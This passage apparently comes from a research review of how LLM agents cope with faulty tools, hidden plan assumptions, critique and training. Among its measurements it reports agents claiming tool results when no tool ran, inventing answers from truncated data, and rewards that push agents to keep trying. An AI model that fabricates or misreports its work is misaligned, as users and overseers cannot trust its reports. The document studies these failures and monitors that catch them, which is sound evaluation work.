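The result matters because most tool calls in ordinary use succeed. If a share *f* of tasks contains a fault, and the warning adds *g* points of success on those tasks but takes away *h* points on the others, it raises overall success only when *f* × *g* > (1 − *f*) × *h*. With silent persistent faults, Claude gained 19.25 points. If such faults occurred in 5% of tasks, the warning would do more harm than good as soon as it cost about one point on the rest. (This counts all failures as equal. A user may well prefer two needless stops to one wrong invoice.)

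Some of the fault-free tasks should contain results that are odd but correct, such as an empty calendar for someone on leave or a negative balance on an overdrawn account. An agent that rejects these results has become more suspicious but no better at telling faults from unusual results.

Scores that count only wrong answers reward this kind of suspicion. If an agent gets 50 of 100 tasks right and then declines 40 of the 100 at random, its wrong answers fall from 50 to about 30, but so do its right answers. A safeguard therefore has to do better than declining the same number of tasks at random. Gurram tested a program that withheld suspicious answers and found that it did no better than this baseline.

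### Faults that do nothing and agents that don't look

A fault has no effect if the agent never makes the call that would trigger it, which happened in 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 runs with faults. Dropping such runs makes the comparison with the undisturbed runs unfair, because the agent's own behavior determines which runs are dropped. In Gurram's experiment, errors rose by 22 points over all pairs and by 44.7 points over those where the altered call and all the others ran without an error. An evaluator should report both figures, because the smaller one is the fair estimate of the overall effect and the larger one describes how a wrong result affects agents that use their tools properly.

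The altered call had no effect on two of Gurram's seven models, though neither had learned to handle faults. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely ran a tool, and GPT-4o mini mostly wrote calls that the tools rejected.

Agents can also answer from memory, as may have happened on some of the FeasiGen tasks. To prevent this, evaluators can run each task once with no tools and discard it if the agent still succeeds, or use invented customers and prices that no training data could contain. Even then, they have to confirm that the agent made the tool calls. In up to 42.5% of the runs that Gurram examined, depending on the model, the agent reported a tool's results when no tool had run. Much of this happened because the test software accepted a final answer written in the same message as a tool call and never carried out the call.

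The wording of a test can prompt the behavior it is meant to measure. An error message that tells the agent to try another tool removes the need to think of one, and an instruction to check for missing tools before starting prompts the check that the evaluator wants to observe. In a comparison of 115 pairs of runs, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to look at the reservation again after changing it. The number of runs in which agents looked fell from 61 to 18, and none of those 18 looked in time. The number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. A score from either version alone would depend as much on the wording as on the agents.

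### How far to trust the judge

Somebody has to decide whether an assumption was stated or ignored and whether the final answer was right, and researchers often leave this to an LLM. The usual way to test a judge is to have two judges rate the same runs and see how often they agree. But they will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

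where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than luck would produce.

In the next table, the chance column follows from the other two.

| What the two judges rated | Agreement | By chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of agent behavior (Kaynar and colleagues) | 67% | about 21% | 0.58 |
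| Final answer against the truth (Kaynar and colleagues) | 94% | about 33% | 0.91 |
| Category of an assumption (Wu) | 88.3% | about 22% | 0.85 |
| Whether an assumption is valid (Wu) | 99.1% | about 97% | 0.66 |

The last row shows almost perfect agreement but a mediocre κ. Two software developers (one of them Wu) reviewed 111 assumptions, and the figures fit only if both accepted 109, both rejected one and they disagreed on one. Nearly every assumption was valid, so two people who accepted almost all of them without reading them would also have agreed about 97% of the time. The κ of 0.66 therefore depends on the one shared rejection and the one disagreement, and doesn't reveal much about the reviewers.

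The first two rows are more informative. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the same 216 runs from RetryRealistic. They often disagreed about whether an agent had drifted off the task, got stuck in a loop or made something up, but seldom about whether its answer was correct, fabricated or an honest failure. When judging the answer, they could compare it with the right one and had only three labels to choose from. A measurement of assumptions should use questions of that kind where possible, such as whether the room was booked and which calls the agent made before it sent the invitations. Marking a written plan requires some judgment, so two people should mark a sample independently.

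Human judges can agree closely and still be wrong. Three people labeled 100 of Gurram's runs and agreed very closely (κ = 0.88, on a version of the measure for more than two raters). Gurram compared their majority verdicts with those of a program that recomputed what the tools should have returned. The verdicts differed on 18 runs. A check against the correct tool output supported the program in 16 of these and the people in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. The people had seen only a description of each task, such as "Event deleted", so they could not tell whether a tool had run.

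LLM judges given the same descriptions missed most of the effect of the altered tool calls. A panel of three measured a 2.5-point rise in errors, while the program measured a 22-point rise.

Giving an LLM judge more information doesn't always prevent errors. He et al. told a judge what the fault was and what evidence would contradict it, then asked whether the agent had relied on the false information. In runs where a fault occurred but the agent had not relied on it, the judge wrongly answered "yes" in 16 of the 20 cases where it gave a verdict. It made the same mistake in only 5 of 32 runs without a fault. The judge seems to have treated the presence of a fault as proof that the agent relied on it, which would make careful agents look as if they had been misled. Evaluators should therefore test a judge on runs where a fault occurred and the agent handled it well, because testing only on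 fault-free runs would have missed most of these errors.

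## Whether critique makes plans more realistic

An LLM that can judge a plan's assumptions after a run could also review the plan beforehand, and the planner could then revise it without any change to the model. The reviewer in such a *critique* may be the same model, another model or an ordinary program, and the results depend heavily on what information it has. A model that rereads its own plan for arranging the review meeting has only the text and its general knowledge, so at best it can point out that room bookings often need approval. A program that reads the booking tool's reply can detect that the booking is marked "pending".

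### GPT-4 as its own critic

Early experiments with self-review went badly. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds, then asked it in a separate query whether its answer was right. If GPT-4 said no, it tried again with the critique and all its earlier attempts in view, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a program that was always right checked the answers. One of these versions gave no criticism and repeated the original question until an answer passed.

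| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 reviews itself | Program names the first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts, checked by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Coloring a network | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-review failed mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It turned down 113 of the 118 correct colorings it was shown, so it rarely kept a correct first attempt.

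Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of criticism matters little and that most of the gain comes from making many guesses and checking them reliably. Three of the four rows fit this conclusion, but in ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 87% of problems when the program identified the first faulty action and only 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong. A faulty action there is usually one with an unmet precondition, so criticism of preconditions can help if it is correct.

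GPT-4 is now an old model, and *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) argues that self-review can work if the model goes through the plan one action at a time and checks each precondition against the current state. But Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four models, also without built-in reasoning, and found no prompting strategy or agent design that reliably stopped the models from ignoring preconditions. They recommend using a program to block impossible actions, which requires someone to write down the preconditions first.

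### Kitchen plans and a checklist

Lu and colleagues tried two kinds of self-review on their *SIMMER* recipes. In the one-pass review, the model received its finished draft with a checklist and wrote a corrected plan. In the step-by-step version, called counterfactual foresight, the model had to predict before committing to each action what the cook would be holding, whether the action's preconditions were met, and whether it created a hazard. Neither version gave the model any feedback from the simulated kitchen.

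| Model | Error-free: no review | One pass | Step by step | Latent failures per plan: no review | One pass | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 35% | 54% | 1.11 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 44% | 52% | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 27% | 24% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 2% | 26% | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.92 |
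| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.73 | 1.35 | 1.32 |

The one-pass review helped GPT-5.4 and Claude a great deal but barely helped the three open models. Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama had more failures in total after the review. Lu and colleagues suspect that weaker models can't criticize a whole plan reliably and do better when they consider one action at a time.

They also describe the step-by-step method as much better than a single review. That was true for immediate failures, such as grabbing an egg with full hands, but the two methods did about equally well on latent failures, which are closer to hidden assumptions. After a single review, 14 of GPT-5.4's plans and 16 of Claude's still had a latent failure, compared with 17 and 20 under the step-by-step method.

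Many of the problems the single review fixed were forgotten clean-up steps. The review cut the number of GPT-5.4's plans with a latent failure from 56 to 14. Plans with an irreversible latent failure, such as contaminated salad, fell only from 24 to 14, while those whose latent failures were all reversible, such as an oven left on, fell to zero.

The step-by-step prompt combines state tracking with safety checks. State tracking alone reduced GPT-5.4's immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but did not reduce its latent failures. Safety checks alone halved latent failures to 0.55 per plan but barely changed immediate failures, which stayed at 1.57.

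Those safety checks list the errors that the audit looks for. One covers using "the same cutting board for raw protein and vegetables without cleaning", which is the paper's main example. The checklist for the one-pass review covers unwashed hands, unwashed vegetables and heat sources left on. GPT-5.4 can evidently apply a condition once somebody has pointed it out, but the experiment can't show whether it would have identified the condition unprompted. When Lu and colleagues skipped the review and instead put a few examples of latent failures in the planning prompt, 32% of plans were error-free, nearly as many as with the review. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the checklist rather than from reviewing the plan.

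The models' settings also changed between conditions. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort without review and at high effort in the step-by-step condition, and Claude had extended thinking only in the latter. DeepSeek's settings stayed the same, so its rise from 1% to 26% is the cleanest evidence that the prompt itself helps. (The size of the effect is also slightly uncertain. The paper's significance test puts the drop in GPT-5.4's latent failures at 0.58 per plan, while its main results imply 0.77. Neither is likely to be chance.)

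### A second model as critic

In the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun and colleagues had six open models revise their answers after either their own review or a separate critic's. In half the runs, the reviewer had the benchmark's list of six kinds of error. The table shows the change in the share of correct answers, in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

| Reviewer | Whole plans | Next steps |
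|---|---|---|
| Same model, no list | +3.4 | −7.9 |
| Same model, with list | +21.7 | −5.0 |
| Separate critic, no list | +14.8 | +3.7 |
| Separate critic, with list | +30.8 | +4.7 |

The list of errors improved whole plans at least as much as a second model did. But the judge marked the plans using the same list, so some of the improvement may come from writing plans to fit the marking scheme.

Self-review made next-step decisions worse for five of the six models, with or without the list. Sun and colleagues blame over-correction, and simple arithmetic shows why it would hurt there and not on whole plans. Suppose a share *a* of the first answers is right, and the review repairs a share *r* of the wrong answers but spoils a share *b* of the right ones. The share of right answers then changes by

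(1 − *a*)*r* − *ab*,

which is positive only if *a* < *r*/(*r* + *b*). With the list, the largest InternVL model went from 22% to 51% on whole plans and from 79% to 72% on next steps. A reviewer that repaired 43% of wrong answers and spoiled 21% of right ones would produce both results. It would break even when about 68% of first answers were right. The two rates needn't really be the same for both formats, but a reviewer can clearly turn from a help into a hindrance just because the first drafts got better.

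In tests by Sun and colleagues, criticism improved agents' plans much more than their results. Three models carried out 200 tasks in each of two simulated environments, with and without one round of criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. Criticism raised the share of plans judged correct by 10.5 to 40.5 percentage points. In one environment, it brought the agents' actions 3.4 to 5.5 points closer to the reference on a 100-point scale. In the other, it raised the average reward by 0.03 to 0.07 out of 1. The results presumably improved less because an agent that sees its tools' output can correct many planning errors as it goes. The critic also appears to have had reference information that the planner lacked, since it was told not to leak any, and a critic in an office would not have that information.

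### Separating the planner from the executor

An agent can also get a second opinion if one model plans and another carries out the plan. Cheng and colleagues tested eight such pairs on the FeasiGen tasks, from which they had removed essential tools. The planner had to break the task down and name the capabilities it needed before either model called a tool. The table shows how often each model went ahead with an infeasible task, alone and as the planner in a pair.

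| Model | Alone | As planner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |

The rate averages 40% for the four models working alone and 12% for the eight pairs. The paper's summary says the average falls from 54.6% to 17.5%, but those figures are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone and for one pair in which GPT-5.5 plans for it.

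Oddly, the two models that went ahead most often when working alone were the best planners when paired. Listing the required capabilities may expose a gap that an agent would otherwise discover halfway through the task. But Cheng and colleagues tested the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so it is unknown how often Qwen would have stopped a task it could have finished.

Letting a single model reason for longer had mixed effects. It cut the rate of going ahead from 75.7% to 61.1% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 72.4% to 57.8% for the 122B version, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest. With reasoning, the largest model tended to end by suggesting things like outside services the user could try, while without reasoning it just said it had no suitable tool. Such suggestions count as going ahead, so the increase may reflect a change in the style of its replies as much as in its judgment.

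### Checking answers against what the tools returned

None of these reviewers can tell that a calendar is incomplete, because the plan doesn't contain that fact. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor for RetryRealistic that also reads the tools' replies. After an error appears, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the run after every step and may advise the agent, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits an answer, ordinary code checks whether its main figures appear in any tool output and recomputes sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. An LLM then checks only whether the answer addresses the right question. The agent may revise its answer once after an objection.

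This design replaced a simpler one that failed. The first monitor simply used an LLM to judge whether the final answer was made up. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

With the final version of the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs with faults, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama models gained the most, about 20 points each. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell 5.7 points. The monitor is a stronger model than any of the agents and has instructions for handling each class of fault, so part of the gain may come from its better advice rather than from catching errors.

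With truncated data, the monitor reduced fabrications only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never stepped in during 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data, because it steps in only after an error and a shortened file produces none. Recomputing the answer doesn't help either. If an agent correctly adds up half a sales file, code that uses the same rows gets the same wrong total.

Two other experiments changed only how the agent itself worked. The instruction never to invent a value, which had helped with denied permissions but not with partial data, lowered overall fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% and correct answers by 0.7 points. Removing the agent's written reasoning left correct answers unchanged but raised fabrication to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with truncated data. So the agents had already been catching some incomplete results through their own reasoning, and without it they invented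 answers where they had previously admitted failure.

### Telling the agent what else it could use

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, removed the LLM from the checking. Their program records rules that each tool's results always followed in normal runs, such as that a price is positive, a status is one of a few words, or an order date comes before a delivery date. If a later result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result unchanged and attaches a note that gives the broken rule and lists tools that might serve instead. The agent may ignore the note.

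Four models attempted 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, all with silent faults. They completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the notes and 90 (28.1%) with them. A fifth model, analyzed separately, went from 5 of 80 to 20. With or without the notes, the prompt told the models to inspect unexpected tool output, so the notes added something that a general warning, like the one in the original ToolMaze experiments, had not.

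Panthi and Abdelfattah then tested parts of the notes separately. Naming the broken rule made no detectable difference compared with a generic caution, but the comparison could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points, so naming the rule may still help somewhat. When they removed the list of other tools, the agents did no better on these tasks than without any note, and restoring the list added 11.4 points.

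The program detects only faults that its rules can describe. Panthi and Abdelfattah injected faults modeled on real incidents, and the program flagged about 46% of them. It caught 25 of the 30 that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of the 27 in plausible text. It would probably miss a calendar that stopped after fifty valid entries.

The notes also made no difference to completion in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps where agents usually succeeded anyway. Agents finished 25 of 32 tasks with the notes and 25 without.

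### Asking a reviewer to find bugs

A reviewer's instructions can affect what it finds in the same material. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to forecast whether a finished software fix would work, then asked again with instructions to look for bugs first. One fix, which turned out to fail, added a field to the list of data that a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that the code building the reply would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%.

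The new instructions lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's average overestimate from 39 to 26 points, Gemini 3 Pro's from 55 to 40 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 34 to 20. The share of failed fixes with a forecast of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%.

A reviewer can make overconfident forecasts more realistic just by lowering all of them. When GPT-5.2-Codex looked for bugs, it lowered its forecasts by 11 points for fixes that worked and 12 for fixes that didn't, so it became no better at telling them apart. A standard statistical correction of its ordinary forecasts brought them much closer to the true success rates than looking for bugs did. Gemini and Claude lowered their forecasts more for fixes that failed, which suggests that they found real problems, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

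### Premortems

In a *premortem*, planners imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. This would test whether the planner can come up with the likely errors itself, which *SIMMER*'s checklists leave open.

The evidence from people is mixed. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff in which teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Teams trained in the premortem were better than brainstorming teams at spotting rare, potentially catastrophic risks. Gandhi (2021) reports studies with 2,345 participants in which the premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But participants who used it also became more inclined to blame outcomes on things outside their control, and did no more than others to improve their results.

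No published experiment seems to have compared a premortem with an ordinary review for LLM agents, though several methods come close. *PIVOT* (2026) requires the agent to write a plan with contingencies before calling any tool. In *PreFlect* (2026), before execution, a reviewer checks the plan against a list of known errors and raises at most two, which should limit trivial objections. In *Devil's Advocate*, Wang, Li and colleagues had agents on simulated websites anticipate failures and remedies before each action. They combined this with two later reviews, so the agents' better results can't be credited to anticipation alone. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), an LLM studies actual failed runs and writes short forecasts of where the faulty action would lead.

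A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers would give one group of agents the instruction "review this plan" and another "this plan has failed; explain why", with the same token limit, and then make some of the plan's assumptions fail. Gandhi's result is a good reason to score what the agents do differently rather than how many possible problems they list.

### The price of a review

The cost of critique varies widely. In a comparison on another 80 ToolMaze tasks, Panthi and Abdelfattah's notes added 7% to the cost of a run and raised the completion rate by 15 percentage points. An LLM that reviewed each tool call before execution added 498% to the cost and raised the rate by 3.75 points, which could be chance. Panthi and Abdelfattah had adapted that reviewer to a different model from its original one, so a better-tuned version might do better. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor made 6.4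 extra LLM calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. Bug-hunting raised the price of a forecast from $0.23 to $0.52. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' most expensive strategies cost 20 to 30 times as much as the cheapest and didn't improve average success.

A review can also reduce token use. When Qwen3.5-122B planned for another model, the pair used about half as many tokens to reject an infeasible task as Qwen did alone.

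The harm from false alarms is harder to estimate. On 114 pairs of runs without faults, Panthi and Abdelfattah's agents completed 74 tasks with the program and 74 without it. The program raised 16 false alarms, and among the affected runs, five tasks failed that had succeeded without it and five succeeded that had failed without it. The true effect could be a loss of up to about 5.3 points on fault-free tasks and a gain as low as 11.25 points on tasks with faults. In that worst case, the program would improve overall completion only if more than about 32% of tasks contained a fault, which is 5.3 / (5.3 + 11.25). At the measured averages, it does no net harm however rare faults are.

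For the review meeting, these results favor using a program to read the status of the room booking, which takes almost no compute and won't misread "pending" as "confirmed". An LLM review of the whole plan is worth running once, before the agent cancels Thursday's meeting, and its checklist should include the facilities desk. Having the agent second-guess every calendar lookup would mostly give it chances to change right decisions to wrong ones.

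## Whether training makes plans more realistic

Reviewing every plan takes extra work and leaves the planner unchanged. Training changes the model itself, so it could make realistic plans the default, but it may also be what makes plans too optimistic.

### Where the habit might come from

Written instructions leave out what readers already know. A recipe rarely tells the cook to wash the cutting board, and a guide to scheduling meetings rarely mentions that facilities staff might refuse a request. A model trained on millions of such texts could learn to write plans with the same gaps. That would fit the *SIMMER* results, but it is a conjecture, because nobody seems to have trained models on instructions with and without the missing steps. Training data also includes troubleshooting guides, complaints and accident reports, however, which describe things going wrong.

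There is better evidence about the next stage of training, when an agent that has learned from text usually practices on tasks with tools and simulated users. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the builders of these practice environments normally make the users clear and helpful and the tools stable.

Shim and colleagues tested the effect of this on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They trained one copy on booking conversations in which GPT-4.1 mini had successfully served cooperative customers, and another on conversations with their four kinds of difficult customer in equal shares. The table shows how often each copy succeeded.

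| Customers in training | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative only | 91.6% | 61.2% | 83.1% | 85.1% | 73.0% |
| Four difficult kinds | 93.5% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 78.4% |

Training on cooperative customers almost certainly helped with difficult ones too, since small models mostly succeeded less than 4% of the time before training, even with cooperative customers. But the trained model still did 30 points worse when customers asked for unavailable services than when they cooperated. GPT-4.1 mini, whose conversations it was trained on, did only three points worse. Training on difficult customers cut the gap to eight points and did not hurt performance with cooperative ones. The test covered only the four customer habits used in training, so it doesn't show how the model would handle others, such as lying.

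*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for broken tools. Across its four models, training on successful runs raised average task success from 33% to 55%, but average recovery from tool failures rose only from 33% to 42%. For one model, recovery fell by four percentage points.

Neither experiment shows that the models had come to expect cooperation. They may just not have learned what to do without it.

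Rewards could also teach an agent to keep trying even when it is unlikely to succeed. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) gave its model a reward of 1 for a correct solution to a programming puzzle and −1 for anything else. If the model has a chance *p* of solving the puzzle, an attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average, while giving up earns −1, so attempting scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero. If giving up earned 0 instead, attempting would score higher on average only when *p* is above one half.

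That rule does no harm when every puzzle has a solution. But Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, trained an agent partly on tasks they had made impossible and still gave no reward for stopping, because such a reward might have taught the agent to give up too early. The incentive to carry on is clear, but its effect is another conjecture, since none of these studies trained the same model with and without a reward for stopping.

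### Learning what an action leads to

*SIMMER*'s world model was a hand-corrected program, but an LLM can also learn to predict the results of its own actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, did this in four steps:

1. They took recorded runs by an expert. At each state *s* in a run, the model proposed several actions that differed from the expert's.
2. They carried out each action *a* and recorded the state *s*′ that followed, such as a new web page or an error message.
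3. They trained the model to predict *s*′ from *s* and *a*.
4. They trained the same model to choose the expert's actions.

The third step minimizes

*L*(θ) = −Σ log *p*θ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*),

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *p*θ is the probability it gives to the state that really followed, and the sum runs over all the recorded actions. The loss is large when the model is surprised.

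Suppose the agent tries to book a free room for the review meeting, and the tool returns "pending". If the model had given that result a probability of 5%, its loss is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. If the tool had returned "confirmed" and the model had given that result a probability of 90%, the loss would have been about 0.1. Training to reduce the loss raises the probability of "pending", which after many such bookings should approach the share of bookings that stall.

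Zhang and colleagues' agents don't simulate an action before they take it, but learning to predict outcomes may still change their plans because the same parameters θ produce both predictions and choices. For example, a model that has learned to predict "pending" may become more likely to check the booking before it sends invitations. Other agents consult a separate world model while they plan, and *SIMMER* obtained predictions in its step-by-step review through prompting alone.

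### What world-model training improved

Zhang and colleagues' method beat training on the expert's actions alone for all three small models on all eight sets of tasks, by 0.9 to 18.4 percentage points.

A 2026 successor, *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (RWML), needs no expert. The agent predicts the results of actions from its own earlier runs. It earns a reward of 1 if a separate embedding model rates the prediction close enough in meaning to the real result, and 0 otherwise. In ALFWorld, a text-based household, RWML raised the share of tasks completed from 13.0% for an untrained model to 32.6%. Training on the exact wording of the same results instead lowered it to 2.8%. A control that rewarded only the format of the predictions reached 15.1%, so practice with the environment alone doesn't explain the gain.

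Meta trained its Code World Model (CWM) on line-by-line records of programs running and on 3 million runs by coding agents. The table gives one or two comparisons from each study.

| Method | Test | Without world-model training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early experience, Llama 3.1 8B | Online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% |
| Early experience, Llama 3.1 8B | τ-bench | 35.9% | 40.8% |
| RWML, then rewards for task success | ALFWorld | 81.0% | 87.9% |
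| RWML, then rewards for task success | τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench | 38.0% | 43.7% |
| CWM's agent runs, 8B version | Fixing software bugs | 18.4% | 22.1% |

The CWM comparison is the hardest to interpret. Training on records of running programs raised the model's accuracy at predicting program output from 44.6% to 73.9% but left bug fixing unchanged. Adding the agent runs improved bug fixing, but the 8B model also learned to imitate the larger models' actions in those runs, so the gain may not have come from learning to predict results.

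All three studies measured task success. None injected faults or counted a plan's assumptions, though two came fairly close. Zhang and colleagues trained models on ordinary tool-use tasks and tested them on versions that lacked a necessary tool, lacked necessary information, or had a very long context. World-model training raised the average score on these versions from 5.3% to 8.9% for one model, from 7.6% to 12.9% for another, and from 6.7% to 7.6% for the third. The models still failed about nine times in ten, and an average over three kinds of change doesn't show how much they improved at noticing a missing tool.

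Training with RWML reduced the share of invalid tool calls on τ²-bench from 24.9% to 8.8%. The trained agent also considered that a customer's phone might be in airplane mode, the kind of condition a plan takes for granted, which the untrained agent had overlooked, but this is only one example.

### If every practice run goes well

A world model learns from what happened in the practice runs it is trained on, so it matters which runs the researchers keep. When *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reproduced the early-experience method for comparison, the model attempted each task four times and was trained only on examples from the highest-scoring attempt.

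Suppose that room bookings stall in 20% of runs, that a run with a stall always scores lower than one without, and that a model is trained on the best of every four independent runs. The best run contains a stall only if all four do, which happens in 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of cases, so the model would learn that stalls are 125 times rarer than they are. If a stall takes up 120 minutes of people's time and a check takes two, checking is worthwhile at the true rate, where it saves an average of 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes, but not at the learned rate, where it saves about 0.2 minutes. Training would have made the agent more confident that bookings go through, even though one in five stalls. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown the effect in a real agent.

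RWML's way of scoring predictions could have a similar effect. If a tool fails at random in 5% of calls, a model that always predicts success gets an average reward of 0.95, while one that predicts failure 5% of the time gets only 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The reward therefore favors ignoring random faults, although it encourages the model to learn predictable ones. Zhang and colleagues' loss avoids this problem because it is lowest when the predicted probability equals the real rate.

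Both Zhang and colleagues and the CWM team deliberately included actions that went wrong, but many of those failures must have been the agent's own fault. A model that sees an error message after an invalid date can learn that dates have to be valid, but it doesn't learn whether a correct booking can stall. Later in training, the CWM team favored long runs that passed every test "without any tool use errors". This reduced the model's editing mistakes, but it would also have removed runs in which the agent met an error and recovered.

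### Practice with broken tools and unclear users

A more direct remedy is to make the training environment unreliable. Chen, Cai and colleagues gave agents vague, inconsistent or rambling users, and tools that failed or returned incomplete, misleading or redundant data. They added this noise to at most half of the attempts at each task. They compared noisy attempts only with each other, so that an agent wasn't penalized for getting a faulty tool, and increased the noise once the agent did almost as well with it as without it.

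Training on a mixture of attempts with and without noise raised success under noise more than the same training without any noise did. The average difference over six groups of customer-service and delivery tasks was 3.8 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 4.7 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Success without noise was also higher, by 1.3 and 1.8 points. Adding noise to every attempt worked less well. The smaller model's success rate on food-delivery tasks without noise was then 14.75%, compared with 13.75% before training and 22.25% with the mixture.

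It is less clear what the agents had learned. In noisy shop tasks, the smaller model made 11.4 tool calls per conversation, compared with 13.7 after smooth training. An agent that had learned to double-check suspicious results would probably make more calls.

Bench2Robust gives the agent a clearer lesson in handling faults because it sorts the training tasks by whether the agent should retry, switch to another tool, or stop. It has nine kinds of fault, six visible and three silent. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 937 shop tasks and tested it on 402 others, with a fault in up to 40% of calls. They also tried adding notes to the agent's prompt that listed how often tasks had recovered from each error with each tool, which tools could replace which, and rules such as retrying at least once.

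| Agent | Success without faults | Success with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Untrained, with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Trained, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Training did not lower success on fault-free tasks, but it helped much less than the notes did. The test software updated the notes after each task according to whether the agent had really succeeded, and an office agent might not have that feedback. The 40% fault rate is also far higher than most agents encounter. When only 5% of calls had a fault, training and notes together still raised success from 53.2% to 62.2%.

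Results were mixed for silent faults. When a tool returned slightly wrong facts, the notes lowered success from 33.8% to 29.2%, and adding training raised it to 39.8%. When the tool returned partial data, adding training raised success by only 4.5 points over the notes alone. Each result comes from a single trained model, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

This kind of training can also teach a new hidden assumption. In Bench2Robust, a call that returns an error message never takes effect, so the agent can always retry safely. An agent that had learned this could pay twice if a real payment tool returned an error after the payment had gone through.

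### Examples of recovery

Vuddanti and colleagues trained their agent by imitation instead of trial and error. They inserted failures into recorded tool-use runs and had GPT-5 write a sensible recovery for each, which produced more than 50,000 training examples. When the trained agent encounters an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the recovery listed for that failure.

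With Gemma 3 12B, the agent recovered from 89.7% of failures, compared with 32.8% after training on successful runs only. About half of the gain came from the lookup, without which Gemma recovered from 61.4% of failures. Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 48.6% without the lookup, about the same as the 49.2% after training on successful runs, so the recovery examples alone apparently didn't help that model. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, which may favor agents that recover the way GPT-5 would.

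The main test mixes tasks with and without failures and gives one success rate for both, so it can't show whether the training hurt performance on tasks without failures.

### Faults that were not in the training

An agent trained on tasks with timeouts may have learned that tools can fail, or only how to handle a timeout. To find out which, researchers have to test it on kinds of faults that didn't appear in its training.

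Most of these studies test agents on the same kinds of failure they were trained on. According to Chen, Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, the noisy training environment contains the same kinds of tool failure as the benchmark that Chen, Cai and colleagues used to test it. Bench2Robust uses its nine faults for both training and testing. It also tests the trained agent on other subjects, where the gains without notes were small: 2.7 percentage points on airline tasks, 1.5 on a general tool-use benchmark, and 0.9 on telephone-support tasks, which could be chance.

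*PALADIN* describes a test on errors that are not in its stored list and reports recovery rates above 79%. But 11 of the 12 figures for this test are the same as those for the main test, so they may not be a separate measurement. According to Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, the 2026 paper *When Simulation Lies* leaves tool failures out of training and then tests agents on them. This is the right approach, but the test has only one failure, always on the first call. That may be the easiest place to recover, because the agent hasn't yet taken any steps that depend on the result.

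These experiments mostly used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Some frontier models already retry reliably after a timeout, so they may benefit less from the same training. However, ToolMaze gave weak evidence that recovery improves more slowly than task success as models grow.

### Plans that a program can check

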